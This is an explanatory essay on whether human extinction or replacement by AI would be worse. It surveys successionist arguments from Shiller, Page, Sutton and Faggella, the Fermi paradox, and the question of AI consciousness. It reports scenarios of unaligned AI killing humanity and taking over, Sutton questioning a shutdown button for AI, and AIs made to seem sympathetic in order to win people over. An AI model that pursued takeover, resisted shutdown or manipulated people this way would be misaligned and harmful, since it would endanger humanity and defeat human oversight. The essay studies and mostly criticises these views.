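# Human extinction or replacement by AI: which would be worse, and what the Fermi paradox adds

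## What is being compared when extinction is set against replacement by AI?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. It could leave a planet with no intelligent life, or artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people had built could continue something like a civilisation without humans. The study of whether either outcome would be bad, and why, is new. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls it existential ethics and gives two reasons why Western thinkers long neglected it. Until the early 1800s, most of them believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete order of creatures in which no kind could ever disappear. Most were also Christians, who expected the world to end in eternal life for believers and so did not think humanity could simply vanish. According to Torres, philosophers have explored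 a range of views systematically only since about 2015.

Two contributors to an internet forum on AI risk assumed the same disaster but disagreed about what would make it worse. One supposed that an AI far more intelligent than people would sooner or later kill everyone, on purpose or by accident, while filling the universe with paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal). This contributor did not think that was the worst case, because a record of humanity would last in the machine's memory, and the machine might even simulate us. It would be much worse, the contributor thought, if the AI were strong enough to destroy us but too stupid to keep itself running, because every trace of us would be lost when it failed. The contributor therefore suggested that if such an AI came to look inevitable, perhaps people should put some effort into making it good at keeping itself running.

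A commenter leaned the other way, preferring to take a chance on aliens rather than have a paperclip AI carry humanity's memories across the universe. A decent civilisation might arise later and settle the galaxy without losing it to an AI of its own. Another reply objected to the premise, because any AI clever enough to kill us could scatter trillions of copies of itself through space and would be very hard to lose by accident. A further reply was that an AI that broke down early might be good news, since a few humans could still be alive to start again.

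That last case is no longer extinction, so it doesn't belong in this comparison. The author and the first commenter still differ partly in their values, since the author cares about our traces and the commenter cares about who ends up with the galaxy. But the commenter also makes a factual assumption that somebody else would come along.

### Three outcomes

In survival, humanity continues and keeps a say over its future. In replacement, humanity dies out and AI systems carry on a civilisation in its place. In total extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor, biological or artificial.

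The question is how to rank replacement by AI and total extinction if humanity does not survive. Nearly everyone who has written on it ranks survival above both, so someone who considers replacement less bad than extinction is not recommending it.

These are not the only possible outcomes. Humans might live on under the rule of their successors. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, compares this to sheep kept in a pen or dogs kept in a house. Humanity would still exist but have no say over its future, which is neither extinction nor survival in the sense above.

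How humans die out does not determine whether AI replaces them. If an AI kills everyone and then breaks down, as in the forum author's worst case, the result is total extinction. Replacement can also happen without any killing, if people dwindle peacefully while their machines take over the work.

### Terminal and final extinction

In the same essay, Torres gives terms for this difference. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out for good, as the dodo did. Final extinction happens when our species also leaves no successors. If an AI with the wrong goals killed everyone and survived, which Torres calls a technological case of parricide, the extinction would be terminal but not final, because the AI would be our successor.

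Torres also uses the term "normative extinction" for cases where humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have, usually taken to be consciousness. Many philosophers hold that a world exactly like ours, with people writing poetry and going to bars, would contain nothing of value if none of them were conscious. On that view, handing the Earth to machines that feel nothing would be no better than leaving it empty, even though only the empty Earth counts as final extinction.

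Torres does not always use the terms this way. In a reply to readers under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post advertising a survey of philosophers, Torres uses "terminal extinction" to include the condition that we leave no successors, which the 2023 essay calls "final extinction".

The word "humanity" causes more trouble than either of these. The review *Extinction of the human species* repeats a widely used definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, under which a risk is existential if it threatens to make "Earth-originating intelligent life" die out early or to permanently destroy its chances of a good future. An intelligent machine built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life. So if it replaced us, such life would not have died out, and under this definition the replacement would be an existential catastrophe only if the machine's future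 were poor. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds another meaning in the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes humanity as something greater than the people who make it up, consisting partly in their cooperation. In this sense, humanity would cease to exist if people stopped cooperating, even if the people themselves survived.

Torres concludes that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things, because one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other wants a better species to take over. Torres is a fierce critic of the futurists concerned, and it is debatable whether most of them are as indifferent to our species as Torres believes, but the ambiguity is real either way. Defining "humanity" as the species *Homo sapiens* avoids it, since nobody can then settle the value of an AI successor by calling it human.

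### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres also separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. One person might say this is bad only because some 8 billion people would suffer and lose the rest of their lives, since nobody suffers from never having existed. Another might say it is also bad because of all the people who would never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan put that number at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth.

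The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was far larger, because only killing everyone eliminates humanity's whole future. Torres describes the badness of the catastrophe as skyrocketing at extinction for someone who agrees with Parfit, but leveling off for someone who counts only the harm to the people who die.

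In Parfit's third scenario, a war kills everyone and leaves no successor. If an AI successor survives, the future is still occupied, though not by humans. Whether the deaths of the last humans still make the outcome much worse then depends on what the successor does with its time, which can't be determined from the death toll.

The way people die can be just as terrible with a successor as without one, so the cases below vary it separately from what follows.

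| | Everyone dies of a disease within weeks | People stop having children and the last of them die of old age |
|---|---|---|
| **No successor** | A pandemic spreads from a laboratory (total extinction) | The Earth is left without people or working machines (total extinction) |
| **AI successor** | An AI releases the same pathogen and carries on (replacement) | AI systems do more and more of the work and carry on (replacement) |

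A fair comparison stays within one column. If we compare a violent AI takeover with a gentle decline in births, the killing alone would make the takeover worse. Within a column, the suffering and the lost years of life are about the same, and we can stipulate the same date. The two outcomes then differ mainly in what comes afterwards.

"Mainly" allows for an exception. Who does the killing may matter morally, as well as how much harm it does, and one of the killers in the left-hand column then takes over the Earth. Someone who thinks murderers should not profit from murder can't call the two outcomes in that column equally bad, though someone who counts only the harm to existing people can.

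### Replacement comes in several kinds

Total extinction is a single outcome, at least as far as our own successors go, while replacement by AI covers many. The AI in these scenarios is usually called "unaligned", which does little to narrow them down. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, defines the term to include any superintelligent AI "that isn't aligned with what we'd ideally want". A commenter on the post points out that the result could be fairly close to what we wanted or wildly different from it. Soares grades possible futures on a seven-step scale from strong utopia to strong dystopia. Judging by their names, two of the middle steps, "Conscious Meh" and "Unconscious Meh", differ only in whether anyone is there to experience them.

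The difference writers stress most often is consciousness. *Unpicking Extinction*, an online survey of positions in this debate, takes from Bostrom the idea of an uninhabited society, which is technologically advanced and full of complex structures but has no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. It objects that Bostrom never explains what would be bad about such a society, or for whom. But one commenter on Soares's post finds it plausible that people, on reflection, would strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures to an empty one, even if none of the creatures were conscious. The comment is about aliens, though, and an AI with a single fixed goal might have little in common with an evolved creature.

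If the successors are conscious, it matters how their lives go. *Unpicking Extinction* points to Brian Tomasik, who worries about suffering in digital minds, and to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues against creating AI systems that can suffer. Replacement by machines that feel nothing might be about as good as an empty world, but if the machines feel a great deal, the outcome could be far better or far worse.

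People might also choose replacement or have it forced on them. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, offered what he called a speculative argument that we should engineer our own extinction and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. That would be a choice, though it is unclear whose. If a few companies arranged the handover and everyone else went along because they could not stop it, the replacement would be hard to class as either chosen or violent.

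Finally, the successors might stay on Earth or spread. Torres thinks only digital beings could build an interstellar civilisation, since space is too hostile for bodies like ours and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 10 billion years at current speeds. An AI that never left the solar system would use up little that anyone else might want, but one that sent out copies of itself could occupy places where other life exists or would later have arisen.

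### Who else might follow us

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. A civilisation that kept spreading from star to star should have had plenty of time to reach us. The reviewer in Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) recalls exploring this with a model in 2010. If spreading civilisations typically lasted more than about 20,000 years, they must have been rare, or one would have visited or colonised the Earth at some point. The reviewer infers that we are probably the first technological civilisation in our galaxy, but calls the model very basic. It does not settle whether civilisations arose earlier in other galaxies.

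The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for the step or steps that stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The hard step could lie in our past, for instance in the origin of life or of complex cells, or it could lie ahead of us, in which case most civilisations that reach our stage get no further. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* ranks the non-existence of aliens among the biggest risks on its list, on the grounds that their absence implies a powerful filter still to come. That inference needs a further argument, because a hard step in the past would also explain their absence.

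Both ideas matter to the choice because they concern who else might follow us. If others would one day settle the space we left empty, total extinction is less bad than it seems, and an expanding AI may displace them. If nobody would, total extinction could leave the galaxy empty forever.

Some people welcome an AI civilisation as humanity's rightful heir, a view known as successionism. Those who would rather leave nothing behind rely on three arguments. The first is that replacement wrongs us. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* finds it hard to think of anyone who would murder them as a worthy successor. The second is that a universe full of artificial minds may contain suffering on an enormous scale, while an empty one contains none. The third is that replacement takes the universe from other intelligences. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* warns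 that the first intelligence to emerge may kill or forestall all the rest, which would count against an expanding human civilisation too.

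## Why do some people think replacement by AI would be better than extinction?

People who welcome AI successors make two claims, often without separating them. The weak claim is that if humanity is going to end, it would be better for AI systems to carry on than for nothing to follow us. The strong claim is that replacement would be better than human survival, so humanity should let AI replace it even if it could survive. Only the weak claim compares replacement with total extinction, but the best-known advocates mostly make the strong one.

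In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But she denies that such a successor could be so much better than us that we should choose to be replaced by it. She would prefer our own descendants to spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less value by some objective measure.

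The strong claim, that replacement is better than survival, implies the weak one, that replacement is better than total extinction, only if we also assume that survival is better than total extinction. Someone who thought human life so miserable that an empty world would be an improvement could prefer replacement to survival and still rank extinction first.

### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

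The idea that it could be desirable for artificial successors to replace humans, at least under certain conditions, is decades old. The philosopher Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), finds it in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1994 article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth*.

In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres quotes another article by Moravec, from 1989, in which he cheerfully predicts that humanity will not outlast the century and suggests ways to speed up its end. Moravec expected that machines would soon design and build themselves, and would then no longer need humans. Most of this is prediction, and even if machines will take over, that is not a reason to be glad about it. Moravec seems to be glad because he thinks of the machines as "the children of our minds", and parents generally hope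 that their children will outlive them.

Google co-founder Larry Page argued for something similar at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. He called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds go free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, or treating some forms of life as inferior just because they ran on silicon. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes this story from physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*.

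The charge of speciesism does not by itself establish Page's strong claim. If silicon minds count for as much as human minds, replacing humans with them leaves the world no better, and the humans still die. Page's claim also depends on his forecast that free digital minds would almost certainly do well, which is uncertain because nobody has built such minds.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, has argued that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it, even though the machines might displace us from existence. He sounded more tentative in an interview for a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer then asked whether he would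 be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK".

These statements support different conclusions. If succession is inevitable, survival is not an option, and we can at most influence what kind of successor we get. In the interview, Sutton ranks replacement above survival, but only if humans stand in the way of a better universe. He can imagine that happening, but this doesn't show that it will.

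Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to turn the idea into a movement. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests how we should define and create a "worthy successor", for instance in *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. He also organised a symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which the journalist Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries this flame, but perhaps not the best one. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss that we could never dream of.

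Someone could say yes and still want humanity to survive, because creating AI successors does not in itself end humanity. Faggella needs a reason why the two cannot coexist. The obvious one is competition for resources, which Derek Shiller makes an explicit part of his case for engineering our own extinction.

### Shiller's argument for making way

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), defends the strong claim with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

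1. We will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, happiness, creativity and the capacity for relationships.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our own faults, such as ageing, cruelty, arbitrary bias and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If we can make future generations much better off and the cost to us is relatively small, we ought to do it, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
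4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures more efficiently and give them much better lives.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

Shiller concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

In a footnote, he sketches an argument that artificial minds could be conscious, though he does not try to prove it. Artificial neurons already reproduce the main functions of biological ones with increasing success. If neurons control everything we do, then a machine with the right arrangement of artificial neurons could behave just as we do. We would then be under considerable pressure to think that it had experiences too, for much the same reasons we think other animals do.

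Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle more fully, starting from the nonidentity problem. A decision to keep polluting for economic gain changes who is born later, so the people who suffer from the resulting warming would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, the decision did not make them worse off, but most people still think it is wrong. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose a much worse future for a small gain to ourselves, we should also choose a much better future even at a small loss to ourselves.

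Shiller addresses the objection that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. He points out that when our choice determines who will exist, we can hardly raise or lower any particular person's well-being. We can only choose whether a group with more well-being or a different group with less will exist. He adds that if future harms counted and future benefits did not, we would have to reject most large policies, since nearly all of them do some harm in the long run.

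Shiller thinks replacement would do little harm to existing people because he rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones. The last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do but does not call it a duty, and individuals might keep the right to have children. By the same principle, he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals.

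Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that we could build in whatever imperfections are good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that we could use medicine and genetics to perfect ourselves. Shiller expects starting from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed to be repaired, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we might still keep a token number of humans in small communities.

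Under that last concession, a few human communities may stay, so Shiller has argued for a much smaller humanity rather than for human extinction.

His argument also doesn't support accepting an AI takeover, even if all its premises are true, because he assumes that the designers get the creatures they want and that the existing population goes along. An unaligned AI that killed everyone would violate both conditions. The argument doesn't establish the weak claim either, because the Future Beneficence Principle requires us to make future generations better off but doesn't require that there be any. Shiller even accepts the philosopher James Lenman's argument that it is not inherently bad for humanity to end sooner rather than later. A reader could therefore agree that replacement is better than survival without learning how either compares with an empty Earth.

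Shiller says that sceptics may read his paper as a reductio, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions is false. He thinks their most natural responses are to deny that we can create artificial minds (or know that we have), to find something irreplaceable in human beings, or to hold that we owe little to future generations. He considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever recognise an artificial mind, but warns that this doubt does not address the moral question and that better science might remove it.

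### The public debate of 2025 and 2026

The Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton appeared called people like him and Page "Cheerful Apocalyptics". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told its author that he often heard such views from AI researchers at dinners and parties. Some of them considered favouring people over AI a symptom of a mind virus. Lanier thought that few people believed this, but that those who did held very influential positions.

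The essay attributes two value judgements to the group: a distaste for the human body and a version of the maxim that might makes right. The second fits Page's wish to let the best minds win, but not the view of Shiller, who forbids coercion and bases his argument on how well the successors would live.

Samuel found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US government policy on AI at Faggella's symposium. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he looked forward to merging with AI, though he expected only a select group to survive the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and so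 the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Both accounts are good evidence that some influential people hold successionist views. But they rely on conversations among people who had chosen to spend time together, so they don't reliably show how common the views are in the industry.

Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This works better against the strong claim than the weak one, because it gives us a reason not to step aside for a supposedly superior species. But if we were going to die out anyway, conscious successors would be valuable to themselves, and Samuel's principle gives us no reason to prefer a future with nobody in it.

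It is less clear whether effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, favors replacement. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, agreed in 2022 that preserving "the light of consciousness" did not require the consciousness to be human. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has said that the movement does not want to replace humans with robots, and one issue of its newsletter calls human flourishing a core value. Torres suspects that these reassurances are marketing. The movement is loose, so its members may also disagree with each other.

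Musk once took humanity's side against Page, but on 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species.

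Musk's sentence is less definite than that. He calls the spread of superintelligence a success for us, but he does not say that humans have to disappear or that disappearing would be better than surviving. He could even be making the weak claim, if he meant that our time on Earth would not have been wasted even if we died out. But the metaphor does suggest replacement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same phrase for one of two possible futures in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. In that future, humanity starts up digital intelligence and then dwindles into a side branch of evolution. In the other, we work out how to merge with the machines.

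In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that public attention to AI successionists obscures people who want to merge with AI. According to Torres, successionists want to build autonomous machines from scratch that would displace us like an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley reject this but still want posthumans to take over, as long as they develop from us through enhancement or mind uploading. Torres counts both groups as favouring human extinction. Some people say they want ordinary humans to live alongside the posthumans, but Torres finds such coexistence implausible because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

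The distinction is a good one, but Torres's classification of particular people depends heavily on that forecast. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for writing that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. Even if Torres is right that everyone else would disappear, someone can hope for uploading without hoping for that outcome.

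How replacement compares with extinction depends a great deal on whether people become the posthumans or are merely succeeded by them. If people became posthumans, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without anybody dying, which Erler calls a benign form of extinction. Whether anybody died would depend on whether an uploaded copy of someone is really that person, a question that does not arise for machines built from scratch.

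### AI successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend the weak claim. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not recommend replacement as an ideal. But they think that if climate change or a highly lethal pandemic ran out of control, it would be useful to have a successor that could preserve what was valuable about humanity and hand it down.

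Lavazza and Vilaça suggest humanoid robots that learn to reproduce our most important characteristics by imitation, using machine learning. They expect that we would find it difficult to decide which characteristics the robots needed to thrive, and propose that an algorithm might make the choice, possibly better than traditional ways of deciding. The algorithm would still need some standard for what counts as thriving, so people could not hand over the whole decision.

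Erler compares the proposal to an insurance policy and asks whether it would work. He worries that it accepts extinction too quickly, since the effort of preparing successors might do more good if it went toward preventing the catastrophe. But he also points out that we can't be certain prevention will succeed, and that it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

Erler's objection is more serious where AI itself causes the extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of AI successors, if it were ready in time, might counteract a superintelligence that had gone rogue. Erler answers that anyone who could build such a network would already have solved AI safety. A friendly system strong enough to protect the successors from the rogue AI should also be strong enough to protect us. If it were not, the plan would depend on the rogue AI leaving the successors alone, and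 it might well take their computing resources. The policy would then cover pandemics and climate disasters but not rogue AI, the danger that most often prompts people to think about AI successors.

Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might be a reasonably satisfactory successor. Erler thinks this unlikely in the standard scenarios, where a powerful and typically unconscious system pursues a goal we gave it in a way we never intended. For instance, it might infect everyone with cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. Because people would have designed such a system as a tool, there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

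Even if AI successors outlived us, their survival might be worth little. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors could lack subjective experience and still be psychologically continuous with us, through a chain of memories, beliefs and desires. Erler does not find this incoherent. If mental states are defined by what they do rather than how they feel, and if goods such as knowledge and friendship do not depend on experience, we might survive human extinction as unconscious machines and even benefit from surviving.

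But he doubts that many of us would want to. He asks how many people would choose to live extra years like a sleepwalker, even if they acquired encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a great novel that nobody, including them, would ever consciously read. He has the same doubt about a world where unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, kept advancing science and culture with nobody there to notice. Erler concludes that the case for the policy would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

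### Is something better than nothing?

Much of the appeal of the weak claim comes from the thought that something is better than nothing. To test this, we can assume that humanity ends at the same time and in the same way in both cases, and leave aside animals and aliens. The empty future then contains nothing good or bad for anyone, so we can give it a value of zero. Replacement is better than total extinction only if *V*, the value of the successor's future, is greater than zero, and the mere existence of a successor does not guarantee that.

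Uncertainty makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the successors have a 20% chance of living well (a value of 100), a 70% chance of feeling nothing (0) and a 10% chance of suffering (−300). The expected value is 20 − 30 = −10. Someone who goes by expected value should prefer the empty world, even though the successors are twice as likely to live well as to suffer.

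The weak claim therefore requires a reason to think that *V* is positive. One possible reason is that the successors would preserve traces of us, as the AI researcher at the symposium hoped when he spoke of human text. But a sealed library on a dead planet would also preserve our books, and it is hard to see why storing them in a working machine would be much better if no conscious being ever read them.

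Another reason is that the successors would share the features that make our own lives valuable. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander considers several of these, including consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals rather than something like a hive mind. He also notes that even an AI devoted to paperclips would study physics to make better paperclip machines, but that some goals might not lead to art or music. An AI could therefore continue our science but not much else that we care about.

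The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. He does not argue that we should die out and leave the world to them, but if he is right, a successor could be worth having for our sake as well as its own. The lives would have to be human-like, so an AI that did nothing but make paperclips would not provide this afterlife.

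## Would a universe run by AI contain anything of value?

If welfare is all that matters, an AI civilisation is better than an empty universe only if it contains conscious beings whose lives are good on balance. These could be the AIs that replaced us or minds those AIs create. Even a ruling system that felt nothing might create conscious beings, because its goal required them or because they were useful workers. For the future to be worth a great deal, there must also be many beings with good lives.

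### Multiplying the doubts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that an AI civilisation contains conscious minds, a 40% chance that their lives are good if they exist, and a 50% chance that there are many of them if their lives are good. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If a civilisation that meets all three has value *S*, and every other case counts as zero, the expected value of replacement is a tenth of *S*. A pessimist who gave each condition a 10% chance would get a thousandth of *S*.

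Even a thousandth of *S* is worth more than an empty universe, and *S* might be enormous. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that human biology limits how long we live, how much joy we feel and how many children we have, and that these limits may loosen for machine minds. A digital mind might also exist in many copies, or run fast enough to live through years in a day. If *S* were 10,000 times the value of a thriving human civilisation that never left Earth, a 0.1% chance of *S* would be worth ten such civilisations.

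Estimating the conditions one at a time may be too pessimistic, because a single fact about the successors could settle all of them. If there is a 5% chance that the successors want to fill the universe with happy minds and know how to do it, the expected value is at least 5% of *S*. But counting every other case as zero is too generous to replacement, because it ignores the chance that the successors suffer.

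### A Disneyland with no children

If the successors and their creations are not conscious, having more of them would not add value. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an uninhabited society of this kind, which he calls "a Disneyland with no children". Its economy would be extraordinarily productive, but nobody would be there to benefit.

Competition could produce such a society even if nobody wanted it. Love, art and hobbies take time and resources that a rival could use to grow, so the most productive systems might lack them. Bostrom worries that consciousness may be a similar disadvantage. If unconscious systems could do the same work with fewer resources, they would gradually replace the conscious ones, and the economy might keep growing even after no conscious beings were left.

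If the AIs were not conscious, replacement would be no better than total extinction for anyone who values only conscious welfare, because factories and scientific discoveries contribute to welfare only through the people who use them.

Some people count satisfied preferences as welfare even if nobody feels the satisfaction. They could say that an unconscious AI that wants paperclips and gets them is doing well, and that its universe is therefore better than an empty one. It is unclear how much better, because an AI with a trillion copies might count as one satisfied individual or as a trillion.

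### Would the successors be conscious?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that sophisticated minds are likely to be conscious whether or not they have the goals their makers intended. One of his reasons is that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and that machines could process it in the same way.

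The octopus is weaker evidence than it seems, because both kinds of brain evolved under constraints that engineers do not face. One of Barnett's critics pointed out that an animal has to learn and think with the same brain, and that pleasure and pain may be evolution's way of making this work. Today, a separate procedure adjusts an AI system during training, and the system never receives the training signal as an input. A machine might therefore not need anything like pain to learn. The critic gave roughly a 20% chance that something like this was right, and admitted that the number was "very made-up".

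Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guess in *Losing the Future* that a superintelligence could reshape the universe without being conscious. They note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played well without consciousness. They think it is clear that the most efficient decision-maker would not run on pleasure and pain, but they do not claim to know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. Deep Blue does not help much with that question, since it never had to reflect on itself or run anything as complicated as a civilisation.

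Research on brains and on existing AI systems has not settled whether AI can be conscious. In 2025, a large consortium published a test of two leading theories of consciousness that used brain recordings from 256 people. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it broadcasts widely among its parts, which a machine could in principle do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. The consortium confirmed some predictions of each theory, but central predictions of both failed. Scientists therefore still have no agreed theory to apply to machines.

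Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into the company's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey concluded that the models had a limited and unreliable ability to monitor their own internal states, but did not claim that they felt anything.

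Asking the systems how they feel doesn't help much either, because they learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned in 2018 that developers would be able to deliberately make AI systems seem sympathetic. He imagined an AI that had the motives of a soft drinks company but was better than humans at seeming human, so that anyone who doubted it looked like a moral monster.

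But even if we knew whether today's AI systems were conscious, we would know little about a civilisation millions of years from now. Its members might have designs nobody has thought of yet. They might start out conscious and give it up because it used too many resources, or start out unconscious and later create conscious creatures.

### What would the successors do with the universe?

Christiano's main question in 2018 was which AIs we should be glad to see take over the stars even if they were not trying to do what we want. He thought people confuse whether an AI has welfare that matters, so that mistreating it would be wrong, with whether fulfilling its goals would be good. He thought the goals were much more important for the long-run future. If an AI wanted huge numbers of some object that turned out to be conscious, he would still not expect much value from the result, because nobody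 would be trying to make the objects' experiences good.

Many people would be happy with whatever our AI descendants chose to do. Christiano suspects this is because they think of AIs as children, but he finds it just as accurate, or inaccurate, to think of AIs as corporations. If we can picture AIs spreading through space and making strange art of their own, we could equally picture an automated PepsiCo maximising some strange equivalent of profit.

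Christiano also argues that an unaligned AI could be a good successor. Suppose that we simulated evolution on a computer until a civilisation like ours appeared, and then gave it control of the real world. It would not be trying to do what we want, but its future would probably be worth about as much as ours if it came from the same range of possible civilisations. Christiano doubts, for example, that having planets 10% smaller would change its moral value. We could also test whether its members would hand over their own world to another civilisation, so that decent civilisations would swap places and ruthless ones would gain nothing. He calls this "completely insane" as a practical plan, and uses it only to argue that good unaligned successors are possible.

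A reader objected that we would welcome such a civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, which would make it aligned after all. This is partly a dispute about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses only for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. But the reader is right that the example gives us no reason to welcome an AI with very different values.

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. An AI's future could fall far short of 0.9 and still be much better than extinction. In the comments on his essay, Christiano agreed with a reader that turning the universe into paperclips would be better than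 extinction.

Barnett doubts that humans would use the universe much better than unaligned AIs, at least by the standards of the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare. Few people want to create as many happy beings as possible. People mostly create other conscious creatures for some further purpose, such as food. Many would also rather protect a wild habitat than build a data centre full of happy minds on it. Barnett expects that people with aligned AI would spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs that worked for them were conscious would depend on whether conscious or non-conscious AIs were cheaper, as it would in an unaligned civilisation. He adds that unaligned AIs trained on human writing would pick up many of our ideas about what is valuable, and might care more about total welfare than we do.

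A commenter who works on preventing AI takeovers replied that nearly all the value would come from those who set out to create it, even if they were a small minority. If 90% of people wanted wealth mainly for status, they might compete for land on Earth or the best-looking stars and have little interest in computing power. The other 10% could then buy most of it cheaply and use it to create good lives. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to agree more with each other than with an AI about what makes a life good. Even if an AI also tried to create good experiences, the experiences it considered good might have a hundredth as much value for the same computing power.

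Another commenter put the disagreement into a toy model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, one of which is yours. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, and weights them equally, so yours gets a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI also holds a thousand, but they are a random sample. Yours has a 1/1,000 chance of being among them and would then get a weight of 1/1,000, so its expected weight is 1/1,000,000. By this measure, human control is a thousand times better for you.

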